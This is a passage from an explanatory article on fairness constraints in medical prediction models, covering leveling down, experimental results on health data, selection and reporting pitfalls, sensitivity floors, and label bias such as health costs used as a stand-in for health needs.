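| One 20% threshold | 87.5% / 60% | 40.6% / 15.6% | 93.75 | 25 |
| Equal opportunity, group known | 60% / 60% | 20% / 15.6% | 80 | 25 |
| Equalized odds, group known | 50% / 50% | 12.5% / 12.5% | 75 | 21.9 |
| Equal opportunity, group unknown | 41.7% / 41.7% | 29.2% / 13.5% | 25 | 11.25 |
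| Equalized odds, group unknown | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0 | 0 |

This case is extreme because it has only three possible scores, and richer inputs would usually give the clinic more options. But *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) describes a similar collapse when prevalence is equal and the data are exact for one group and noisy for the other. For example, suppose a test is always right in one group and sometimes wrong in the other. If the clinic treats positives more often than negatives, ill people in the first group, who all test positive, are treated more often than ill people in the second. Without knowing the group, the clinic can meet equalized odds only by ignoring the test. If it knew the group, it could instead deliberately add errors in the first group.

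Yang and colleagues give conditions under which both groups' rates must move in the same direction. For each type of patient, they calculate (*r* − *t*)/ν. Where the constraint might reverse a decision, this ratio is in effect the expected loss from reversing it per unit of gap closed. The best rule starts with the reversals that have the smallest loss per unit.

- Both rates fall, or at least don't rise, if the highest ratio among patients who resemble one group is no greater than the lowest ratio among patients who resemble the other. Every reversal then takes treatment away.
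- Both rates rise, or at least don't fall, if the ratios are separated the other way round. Every reversal then adds treatment.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are hard to meet. The condition for falling rates holds only if the original rule flagged nobody who resembles the disadvantaged group. The clinic doesn't meet it, because it was treating people with a score of 25%, who slightly resemble B, but both of its rates still fall. When neither condition holds, tightening the constraint can push a group's rate first below its original level and then above it.

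Both groups can also be worse off when their rates rise. If the treatment were much safer and the threshold were 8%, the clinic would meet the condition for rising rates. Treating everybody would equalize sensitivity with the least loss of benefit. Both sensitivities would reach 100%, but both groups would be worse off because everyone with a 5% risk would get a treatment not worth having.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) use invented hiring data to show what can go wrong when a model must equalize rates without being given group membership. Past employers hired on experience alone, and the women in the data have less of it on average. A model that must hire men and women at similar rates, without sex as an input, favors applicants with long hair. It rejects some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model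 would have hired, and accepts some long-haired men. Lipton and colleagues prove that group-specific thresholds are the most accurate way to reach a given pair of hiring rates. They also point out that if the inputs fully reveal the group, a powerful enough model can reproduce those thresholds even if group membership is not an input.

### How general the result is

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, found leveling down even when they counted only positive decisions and ignored their quality. They studied support vector machines, which separate positive from negative cases with a boundary, and proved that tightening a parity constraint can reduce the number of positive decisions in both groups. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) also warns that maximizing welfare under a fairness constraint can harm both groups. It proposes that the decision maker instead first find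 the policies under which no group could gain without another losing, and then pick the fairest of them. In the clinic, only the original rule would pass the first step, because it is the best rule for both groups.

A constraint might still help later if it encouraged developers to collect better data, as Hardt and colleagues hope. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2019) argue in *'Un'Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* that it could have the opposite effect. In their economic model, a profit-maximizing firm gains less from a more accurate algorithm when it must meet a criterion such as equal opportunity than when it must treat everyone alike. The firm may therefore invest less in accuracy, which can leave everyone worse off, including the group the rule was meant to protect. Which effect is stronger in a hospital probably depends on who pays for the data and whether anyone rewards accuracy.

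The argument that parity cannot help either group depends on three assumptions. The first is that the recorded outcomes are accurate, or at least equally accurate in both groups. The second is that each type of error does the same harm in both groups. If the treatment worked less well in A, A's best threshold would be higher than B's, and using the same threshold for both would be a mistake. The third is that everyone above the threshold can be treated. If places are limited, a place taken from A can go to somebody in B who would benefit, so B may gain even if the total benefit falls.

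The model must also be well fitted and calibrated in each group. Suppose it gave a score of 15% to the 160 people in B whose risk is 25%. The clinic would leave them untreated, and B's sensitivity would be 20%. An equal opportunity constraint might then lower B's threshold enough for them to be treated, which would add 10 to B's benefit. Correcting the scores would achieve the same gain without reducing A's benefit.

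## What experiments with fairness methods on health data found

The clinic's scores were accurate, so equalizing its error rates could only do harm. Real models make avoidable mistakes, and a method that makes developers pay attention to a neglected group might correct some of them. Experiments can test this, but their results are easy to misread because a gap between groups can close in different ways.

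Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% in one group and 60% in another, and a fairness method closes the gap without changing either group's false positive rate.

| What happened | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| The better-served group fell | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| All groups fell | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The worse-served group rose | 80% | 80% | 0 |

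Anyone who sees only the gap cannot tell the last three rows apart. Mixed results are also possible, such as both groups ending up at 70%. If the false positive rates also change, a rise in sensitivity may only mean that the model now flags more people.

### Hospital and insurance records

Pfohl and colleagues ran an early large test of the training penalties described above. They used records of 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, 8.07 million people in an insurance claims database, and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. The outcomes were death, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, though not every database had all of them. With race, sex and age as sensitive attributes, there were 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. For each combination, they trained neural networks with six penalties, each at ten strengths. The penalties were an average-score version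 and a distribution-matching version for each of demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

With few exceptions, increasing the penalties for violating equal opportunity or equalized odds steadily lowered AUROC and the other performance measures in every group. Calibration generally got worse too.

In these experiments, performance fell for the worse-served group too, which was not mathematically necessary. If one group's ROC curve lies entirely above the other's, a developer who knows each patient's group can match the curves by degrading only the higher one.

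Demographic parity had more mixed effects, and in a few cases a group gained. The ordinary model for readmission at Stanford had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and at least 0.77 for the other groups. A strong demographic parity penalty raised the AUROC for Black patients to 0.69. This gain is fragile because it is based on roughly 45 readmissions among Black patients in the test set. The Stanford data included 7,813 Black patients, of whom 5.8% were readmitted, and the test set was a random tenth of the data.

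The experiment may also overstate how much fairness methods usually reduce a model's performance. The penalized networks kept the training settings that worked best without a penalty, and Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that imposing fairness as an explicit constraint might reduce performance less. They compared whole distributions of scores and didn't set a decision threshold, so the results don't show how many patients would have received different care.

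### Chest X-rays

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on two public collections of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The models predicted whether an X-ray showed a collapsed lung, a fracture, or no abnormality. Four methods were designed to achieve equalized odds, and three to get the best result for the worst-served group. The two simpler methods were to train a separate model for each group and to repeat images from smaller groups until all groups were the same size (balanced training).

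Ordinary training left large performance gaps between groups, especially by age, with the worst results for older patients. To see how closing a gap would affect performance, Zhang and colleagues gradually strengthened three of the equalized odds methods. All three eventually reached equalized odds between ethnic groups, but by then AUROC had dropped sharply in every group and the scores were much less well calibrated. No group gained at any strength, because every increase in sensitivity came with a fall in specificity.

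The methods designed to help the worst-served group did no better than balanced training on any measure. One of them, GroupDRO, repeatedly increases the weight of whichever group the model currently fits worst, much like the regulator in the minimax game. Another, Just Train Twice, trains a second model that gives extra weight to the images the first model got wrong, and it seemed to worsen both performance and calibration. Balanced training sometimes beat ordinary training, mainly on AUROC, so attention to smaller groups had some value.

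Zhang and colleagues say they chose their decision thresholds for illustration. Many of the labels were also wrong, which is another reason to interpret the results cautiously.

### Why deep networks level down

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, offer an explanation based on experiments with photographs of celebrities. They divide a classifier's error in each group into label noise (*N*), systematic error (*B*) and the extra error that comes from applying the classifier to new images (*V*). The gap between two groups is then

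gap = |(*N*(A) + *B*(A) + *V*(A)) − (*N*(B) + *B*(B) + *V*(B))|

A simple model can't fit all its training data, so *B* is large and a developer can trade one group's errors against another's during training. A deep image classifier can fit nearly every training image, including any mistakes in the labels. *N* and *B* then almost disappear, which leaves

gap ≈ |*V*(A) − *V*(B)|

A fairness penalty calculated on the training images has little to correct, because the classifier is already right about nearly everyone in both groups and its errors appear only on new images. But a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies equalized odds, so almost anything that makes the classifier worse overall can narrow the gap in error rates between the groups.

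Zietlow and colleagues tested several published methods on 13 facial attributes, with men and women as the groups. All the existing methods lowered accuracy in both groups. Only their own method raised it in the worse-served group. This method blends similar photographs into synthetic ones. An adaptive version adds these for whichever group the model currently performs worst on, judged by images outside the training set.

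| Training images | Groups | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Sensitivity gap, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Sex | Ordinary | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| 10,000 | Sex | Adaptive | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| 160,000 | Sex and true label | Ordinary | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| 160,000 | Sex and true label | Adaptive | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

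In the first comparison, one model was more accurate overall and slightly more accurate for the worst-served group, but its gap in sensitivity was larger, so anyone choosing by the gap would have rejected it. In the second, the worst-served group gained more than six points while overall performance fell by 1.6 points. This is the kind of trade-off people usually mean when they talk about fairness and accuracy.

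Training on randomly altered copies of the photographs, a much simpler technique, raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 89.2% to 90.2%, while the synthetic photographs alone raised it to 89.6%.

The explanation fits the X-ray results well, since those models were also deep image classifiers. It's less clear what happens with tabular data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods on such data and found a zero-sum pattern instead. The methods lowered the share of people flagged, the sensitivity and the false positive rate in the privileged group, and raised all three in the unprivileged group.

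Pfohl and colleagues found losses in every group on hospital records, but they measured something different, so both results can be true. Flagging more people in a group raises both its sensitivity and its false positive rate, even if the model ranks the group's members worse than before. A group can therefore gain sensitivity while its AUROC falls.

### How selection and reporting hide the loss

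Researchers usually have to choose which of a method's many candidate models to report. Zhang and colleagues chose the version of each method with the highest AUROC in the group where it performed worst. Strong fairness penalties lowered AUROC for every group, so this rule selected weak ones. As a result, the equalized odds methods looked fairly harmless in the main comparison but didn't close the gaps between groups. Choosing the version with the smallest gap would have selected strong penalties and made the same methods look successful. The damage to performance became visible only when they plotted each group's results at every penalty strength.

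The usual metrics add to the problem. Zietlow and colleagues observe that most papers report overall accuracy and a gap between groups, and treat a fall in both as a successful trade of accuracy for fairness. These two numbers don't show whether the worse-served group gained anything, because both also fall when accuracy drops for every group and drops most for the better-served one.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, designed a selection rule to avoid this. They carefully tune an ordinary model, then rank each fairness method's models by how each group's accuracy changed. The best outcome is a gain for both groups, followed by a gain for the disadvantaged group at the other's expense. If all of a method's models harm both groups, they report the one closest to the ordinary model, because choosing the one with the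 smallest gap between groups could reward random guessing.

They tested about a dozen methods on seven image collections, two of them photographs of skin lesions. Most of the specialized methods did not reliably beat the well-tuned ordinary model. Training on altered copies of the images often improved both accuracy and fairness, as it had for Zietlow and colleagues. The choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and its learning rate also had a large effect on the gaps. Some published successes may therefore come from comparing a carefully tuned fairness method with a poorly tuned ordinary model.

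Accuracy is a weak test of harm for skin cancer, though, because about 86% of the images in each of the two skin collections show no malignancy. A model could become more accurate in every group while missing more cancers, if it also raised fewer false alarms.

*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a different safeguard, taken from drug trials. A fairness method must be "non-inferior", meaning that its predictive performance may not fall below the original model's by more than a set margin. Some methods reduced disparity but failed this test. Ranking by disparity alone would have favored these methods, which a clinician should reject. A model can pass the test and still perform too poorly to use. On CheXpert, several models did little better than chance for the youngest patients, and no method improved them enough to justify their use.

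### Floors instead of parity

The most promising recent results come from requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates across groups. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026), in *OxEnsemble*, set a minimum sensitivity for every group in two collections of skin images. Some groups were very small, with as few as 60 images of disease. Developers need to hold back some images to check that the model meets the minimum, but small groups have too few images to leave any out of training.

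To solve this, they train 21 classifiers, each with a different part of the data held back. They adjust each classifier until it meets the floor on its own held-back part, then take a majority vote. They prove that the vote also meets the floor if, among ill people in every group, the classifiers are more likely to be confidently right than confidently wrong.

To compare methods without choosing a single minimum sensitivity for the worst-served group, Rystrøm and colleagues calculate the best accuracy available at each minimum from 50% to 100% and take the average. Their method averaged 67.7% on Fitzpatrick17k, where the groups differ in skin tone, compared with 51.3% for an ordinary model. On HAM10000, where the groups differ in age, the averages were 71.1% and 65.7%. A developer who requires a given sensitivity for the worst-served group can therefore lose less accuracy by using their method.

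The error rate is still high, since an accuracy of 71% means errors on 29% of images. If about 86% of the HAM10000 images show no malignancy, as in Tan and colleagues' version, a sensitivity of at least 50% in every group limits missed cancers to 7% of all images, so most of the errors must be false positives. The average accuracy doesn't show which groups would get them.

Small groups also make a floor hard to guarantee. To be confident that sensitivity will be at least *k* on new data, Rystrøm and colleagues calculate that a developer must observe at least

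*k* + *z* × √( *k*(1 − *k*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*) )

on the held-back data, where *m* and *n* are the numbers of ill people in the held-back and new data, and *z* depends on the confidence required. With 60 ill people in each and 95% confidence, a floor of 90% requires an observed sensitivity of about 99%.

They also tested equal opportunity on eye images from patients with and without glaucoma. The method reduced the gap in sensitivity between racial groups from 6% to under 5% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Still, they consider a floor more relevant to medicine, because a classifier that flags nobody satisfies equal opportunity.

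### Smaller gaps with little overall loss

Several recent experiments narrowed gaps between groups with almost no loss in overall AUROC. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) considers age, race and sex together. In each batch of training images, its method finds the group whose ill members have the lowest average score and the group whose well members have the highest. It then penalizes the model if these people's scores overlap with those of people with the opposite diagnosis. This directly rewards better separation of ill and well people in the groups with the worst scores, unlike a penalty that only compares groups.

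One fairness method reduced a measure of disparity in equalized odds from 0.354 to 0.226 on 3,300 glaucoma scans and from 0.254 to 0.127 on 82,282 chest X-rays. AUC fell by 0.006 and 0.007, respectively. Other methods reduced AUC by as much as 0.061 on the glaucoma scans.

These are impressive figures, and the nearly unchanged AUC makes a general collapse unlikely. But the disparity measure compares the lowest group rate with the highest:

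disparity = 1 − ½ × (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR)

Kurian and colleagues report the overall AUC and the ratios between groups' sensitivities and false positive rates, but not each group's own rates, so it is unclear which groups gained. Sensitivities of 80% and 70% have the same ratio as 64% and 56%. A ratio can even improve while both groups do worse. If the false positive rates rise from 10% and 20% to 20% and 30%, the ratio improves from 0.50 to 0.67, although more people without the condition get a false alarm in both groups.

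*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) also reports a negligible trade-off. In data from two hospitals, adjusting the models for equal calibration or equal false negative rates left overall AUROC within 0.01 of the original. The calibration result is not surprising, since correcting miscalibrated scores doesn't require making anyone's predictions worse. The false negative result is a better counterexample to the earlier studies, although at one hospital the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The adjusted models could also flag different patients even if AUROC stayed the same.

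Some of the reported gains are too uncertain to interpret. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a study of pneumonia detection in men and women, a combination of methods raised AUROC from 0.859 to 0.864, well within the margin of error. Adversarial training alone reduced the gap between the sexes to 0.003, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.044 to 0.049, so a meaningful gap in either direction is still possible.

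Methods that adjust thresholds after training have done less well. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, which studied patients taking medication for opioid addiction, found that threshold adjustment often narrowed gaps by worsening sensitivity and false positive rates in all the groups. Making some decisions at random can worsen both rates for the same group, whereas moving a threshold alone raises or lowers both, so one improves as the other worsens.

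Reducing one disparity in error rates can also increase another. In *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities*, a threshold method reduced the range of false negative rates across ethnic groups of women by 3.6% but widened the range of false positive rates by 9.8%.

### How often the methods work

Published results are encouraging. In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of attempts to reduce bias in clinical algorithms and found that 86% reported success. Three studies reported that their methods didn't work, and two found no effect. The review covers nothing published after November 2022 because they wanted to study the period before large language models became common.

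The 86% figure is hard to accept as it stands. The studies used their own definitions of success, and many counted a smaller gap as success. None involved testing the method in a working clinic or asking patients or clinicians how large an improvement would matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect that researchers publish their successes more often than their failures.

Fairness methods succeeded much less often when many were tested systematically on one problem. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) applied 12 methods, alone and in combination, to seven types of model. The models predicted the two-year risk of stroke in 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The groups were defined by race (Black or white) and sex together.

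Most runs did not reduce the equalized odds gap, which the methods were meant to narrow at some loss of accuracy. The gap shrank in only 22.3% of the runs with a single method and 26.2% of the runs with combined methods. On average, single methods widened the gap by 0.07 and combinations by 0.16. The combinations also lowered AUROC by an average of 0.048.

The same methods had worked better on artificial data. Souligne and colleagues had added a specific kind of bias to that data that each method was meant to correct, whereas developers in a real hospital rarely know which kind of bias their data contain.

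In experiments by Souligne and colleagues, choosing a different ordinary model reduced the equalized odds gap more than most of the fairness methods did. XGBoost and random forest had the same AUROC of 0.824, but their gaps were 0.500 and 0.063. A combination of fairness methods reduced the random forest's gap to 0.014 and lowered AUROC by about 0.01. The study judged success by overall performance and the gaps between groups, so these figures don't show which groups gained or lost. A small gap might also mean that a model flags very few people in any group.

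Some of the difference between 86% and roughly a quarter must come from the choice of problem, since stroke prediction may be unusually hard to improve. A researcher who tries many configurations and publishes the best one can also report a success even when most of them fail. The lower figure is probably a better guide for a hospital that plans to apply a standard method to its own model.

### Thresholds without a clinical reason

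Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, show how much the assessment of a method can depend on the threshold. They predicted deaths in intensive care with data from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. The test set had 4,400 stays, of which 494 ended in death. Reweighting, a standard method that gives some patients more influence during training, looked excellent on accuracy and AUROC, and its false positive rate was close to zero in every group.

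It also missed most of the deaths. Its median sensitivity was between about 15% and 45% across ethnic groups, compared with about 70% to 96% for the ordinary model and the other methods. High accuracy meant little, because a model that predicted no deaths would be right 89% of the time. Sensitivity had fallen in every group, but the false positive rates alone would not have revealed this because they were nearly equal across groups.

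The high AUROC suggests that the reweighted model still ranked patients well, and that many of the missed deaths resulted from applying the same 50% threshold to lower scores. A lower threshold could probably identify many of those patients.

Al Noman and colleagues also tried their own method, which equalizes the groups' sizes rather than their error rates. They retrained the last part of the model on equal numbers of patients from each of 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance. False positive rates fell in all three insurance groups, including from about 31% to 23% among Medicare patients, while sensitivity stayed at around 80% or higher. Part of this apparent improvement might again come from the scores shifting while the threshold stayed fixed.

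Reporting rates for each broad group can still hide large differences within it. The retrained model's sensitivity was 80.5% for Black patients overall. It identified 17 of the 18 deaths among Black women with Medicare, but only 2 of the 5 among Black women in the "other" insurance category. Five deaths are too few to establish a difference, and half of the 30 combinations had five or fewer deaths.

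A 50% threshold implies that a false alarm is as bad as a missed death, which few intensive care doctors would accept. Al Noman and colleagues agree that choosing a model for use would require a clinically meaningful threshold or explicit weights for the two errors.

Kurian and colleagues chose their thresholds with Youden's *J*, a common statistical rule that maximizes sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Using this rule implies a strong assumption about how harmful a missed case is compared with a false positive. In a group with prevalence *p*, flagging someone with risk *r* raises sensitivity in proportion to *r*/*p* and the false positive rate in proportion to (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*). The first increase is larger when *r* exceeds *p*, so the best threshold for a calibrated model under this rule is the prevalence in the data.

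In the glaucoma data, 52% of the scans showed the disease, so the rule implies a threshold of 52%. That threshold is right only if a false alarm is slightly worse than a missed case. If the researchers had collected more scans from healthy people, the implied harm of a false alarm would have fallen, although the disease and its treatment were the same.

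## When the trade-off comes from faulty labels or thin data

The experiments so far measured gains and losses against the recorded outcome, or label. If labels are wrong more often in one group than in another, the data have label bias. A change that lowers accuracy on the labels may then improve decisions about patients.

Suppose doctors miss a random half of the cases of illness in the clinic's group B and record those patients as healthy. A model fitted to these records would be calibrated on them, but its scores for group B would be half the true risks: 2.5%, 12.5% and 25%. The clinic would treat only the 40 people with the highest score. The 160 people whose true risk is 25% would score 12.5% and go untreated.

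According to the records, 20 of those 160 people are ill, so treating them would have a benefit of 20 − 140/4 = −15. In fact 40 of them are ill, so the benefit would be 40 − 120/4 = 10. An analyst with only the records would report a loss from a change that helps group B.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found label bias in a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

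The tool used one year of a patient's insurance claims to predict health costs, on the theory that people who need more care cost more. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. Doctors decided whether to enroll those between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

An auditor who compared the scores with the cost label would have found little wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same example, notes that the tool predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues also had health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, which showed that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients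 had 3.8.

The averages for the whole sample suggest why:

| Yearly average | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Health costs | $7,540 | $8,442 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions, but their care cost only 12% more. They also had fewer ordinary appointments and more emergency visits. This pattern fits the explanation that unequal access to care kept spending on them low relative to their illness.

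Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Research Insights*, a summary by the US health care foundation NIHCM, explains that 46.5% is the share if Black and white patients who qualify automatically are equally ill. The figure does not come from retraining the tool.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, and worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with the number of chronic conditions. Retraining with this label reduced the bias by 84% according to NIHCM, or 86% according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

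Unlike leveling down, this correction would benefit some patients. Places in the program are limited, so some healthier white patients would lose theirs to sicker Black patients. The corrected model would still look less accurate on the original cost label, because a model that predicts illness usually predicts costs less well.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so the true disparity could be larger. The program is also meant for the patients who would benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs.

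### When a fairness constraint can raise true accuracy

The obvious remedy is a better label. If a hospital doesn't have one, a fairness constraint can sometimes compensate for the label bias, even when the size of that bias is unknown.

In the clinic with faulty records, doctors miss group B's illness at random, so the ill people they identify are representative of all the ill people in B. The records therefore give the right sensitivities for the current rule, 87.5% in A and 20% in B. If the groups are equally large, the way to equalize sensitivities that loses the least benefit, according to the records, is to bring both to 60%. Group B then gets exactly the treatment it should, and its true benefit rises by 10 per 1,000 people. But A's falls by 13.75 per 1,000, because the best rule for real patients does not have equal sensitivities. With 1,000 people in each group, the total loss is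 3.75 in reality, but 28.75 when calculated from the records.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out when equal opportunity removes the whole error. It assumes that the best classifier flags the same share of each group and has the same error rate η in each, which implies equal prevalence. Group A's data are accurate. Group B makes up a share *r* of the population, and only a share β₁ of its ill people and β₀ of its well people appear in the data. A share ν of the ill people who appear have the wrong label. These errors are random within each category.

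The most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the faulty data is then also the most accurate on the true data, provided that

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0

If the first inequality fails, flagging nobody looks better on the faulty data, and if the second fails, flagging everybody does. The constraint ties the groups together, so a classifier that wrongly ignores ill people in B must also ignore ill people in A, where the data are accurate and the mistake raises the measured error. Group A must therefore be large enough, and the outcome predictable enough, for that increase to outweigh the apparent gain in B. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%, equal opportunity works for any amount of bias that leaves some of B's ill people in the data.

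The clinic example depends on group A being large for the same reason. Suppose A had the same true risks as B, so that the best rule had a sensitivity of 60% in both. Equal opportunity would restore the right treatment in B only if A were more than 1.5 times as large. With a smaller A, the solution with the smallest loss on the records would be to stop treating A's members at 25% risk, which would harm A without helping B.

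Different faults in the data can undermine different fairness definitions. Equalized odds fails when ill people in group B are labeled healthy, because each one the classifier correctly flags counts as a false positive. Demographic parity can fail when ill people are missing from group B's data, because the best classifier then appears to flag too few people in that group.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. It also extends the result to error rates that vary between patients, and gives conditions under which demographic parity works. The proof works because random errors of this type change group B's scores but not the ranking of its members, so a different threshold can correct for the errors. If doctors mostly missed illness in people who live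 far from a hospital, the ranking could change, and no threshold would be enough.

Equal prevalence is a strong assumption in medicine. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested models with and without it. They treated the reoffending records in the COMPAS data as the truth and added label errors that counted against one group. When they selected test data in which the groups had equal true reoffending rates, models trained toward demographic parity were often less accurate on the faulty labels but more accurate on the true ones. When the true rates differed, enforcing parity lowered accuracy on the true labels if the label bias was small and raised it only once the bias was large.

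Wick and colleagues assume that groups are equal and then find that equal treatment improves accuracy. They acknowledge that this is somewhat circular, but reply that the improvement was not guaranteed, since random guessing is also fair without being accurate. *ABCFair* (2024) compares fairness methods on school performance data that include both a biased and an unbiased label. Methods that looked better on the biased label did worse on the unbiased one, so a benchmark with biased labels can rank methods in the wrong order.

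Whether simpler corrections work also depends on the type of bias. Blum and Stangl prove that giving more weight to people in B who are recorded as ill can correct for missing people or wrong labels, but not always for both together. *How to be fair?* (2024), which reexamined Wick and colleagues' results, found that a standard reweighting method corrected for bias in who was included in the data but not for bias in the labels.

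### When a group is too rare in the data

Training data with too few members of a group can mislead a developer even when the labels are accurate. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) studied models trained on one mix of groups and used on another. They assumed that a model's average error within each group stays the same and only the groups' shares change.

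Suppose an ordinary model has an error of *e*(A) in the majority and a higher error of *e*(B) in the minority, while a constrained model has the same error *e*(F) in both. The constraint reduces overall error in the new population only if the majority's share there is below

(*e*(B) − *e*(F)) / (*e*(B) − *e*(A))

If a model's error rate is 10% for majority patients and 30% for minority patients, and the constraint makes it 18% for both, the constraint lowers overall error only when the majority makes up less than 60% of the population. A developer whose training data were 90% majority patients would see overall error rise from 12% to 18%, but in a population split evenly between the groups it would fall from 20% to 18%. If the constraint instead raised the majority's error to 30% and left the minority's unchanged, it would not lower overall error in any mix of patients.

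Maity and colleagues tested an equalized odds constraint on the COMPAS data, with four groups defined by race and sex. The constrained model was less accurate than the unconstrained one on the original mix of groups (66.0% against 66.8%) but more accurate when all four groups were the same size (65.2% against 63.4%). The gain is modest, and few hospitals have patient groups of equal size. A developer who knows the new mix could also weight the training data to match it.

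Like Blum and Stangl, Maity and colleagues find that a fairness constraint can recover the best model for real patients only if that model satisfies the constraint. Even then, some kinds of bias in the training data push the constrained model further from the best one. The best rule for the original clinic has unequal rates, so this kind of argument can't justify enforcing equal rates there.

### An audit of X-ray labels

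Researchers can check labels directly. In the chest X-ray study, Zhang and colleagues used labels from a program that applies fixed rules to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports. They asked a radiologist to read 1,200 reports that the program had labeled "No Finding", meaning no abnormality. The radiologist confirmed only 64.1% of these labels. If the radiologist was right, a perfect model would appear to make about 430 mistakes on these cases.

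The labels were worst for patients aged 80 and over and best for those aged 18 to 40. The models also performed worst on older patients, so the labels may account for some of the performance gap between age groups. But age could explain both problems, since older people often have several conditions at once, which makes their reports harder for both programs and people to interpret.

Label quality did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, so label bias is unlikely to explain the large drop in performance when Zhang and colleagues enforced equalized odds between ethnic groups. But the audit covered only one label, and the radiologist saw the reports and not the images, so the audit could not detect abnormalities that the original radiologists had missed.

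Zhang and colleagues looked for such errors using Obermeyer and colleagues' approach, comparing the scores with other outcomes, including death in the hospital. At the same predicted chance of "No Finding", patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" were more likely to die than other patients. The comparison is informative only if people who are equally likely to have a normal X-ray are also equally likely to die, whatever their group. That is doubtful when comparing age groups, because older patients die more often for many reasons that a chest X-ray doesn't show.

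### Small samples, weak predictors and new hospitals

When a group is small, a model is harder to test as well as to train. If a model's true sensitivity is 80% and the test set has 25 ill people from a group, the measured sensitivity can easily be off by 16 percentage points in either direction. With errors that large, a test can miss a real gap between groups or show one that is only noise.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness and Performance*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem of thin data when they tested whether AI methods for cleaning up noisy X-rays affect the fairness of later diagnoses. Across 36 combinations of diagnosis and method, the equalized odds gap changed significantly in 8 for sex, 12 for age and none for race. The margins of error for race were large, and some changes became significant when the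 researchers left out the smallest groups.

Data from more patients will not help much if the measurements are worse for one group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians. A model that takes race into account could learn that a normal reading is weaker evidence of normal oxygen in a Black patient. But without a more reliable measurement, it couldn't tell which patients with normal readings had low oxygen, even with a fairness constraint.

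Adding predictors usually helps a model, but when the labels are biased it can make predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this happens when the added predictor is related to the label and the true outcome in opposite directions, among people who are alike on the other predictors. Their main example is arrests as a label for crime, but the same could happen with health costs as a label for illness. Suppose two patients had the same costs last year, and one lives next door to a hospital. That patient probably gets more care for any given illness, so the same costs suggest better health. But that patient is also likely to have higher costs next year. Including distance from the hospital would then improve predictions of cost and worsen predictions of illness.

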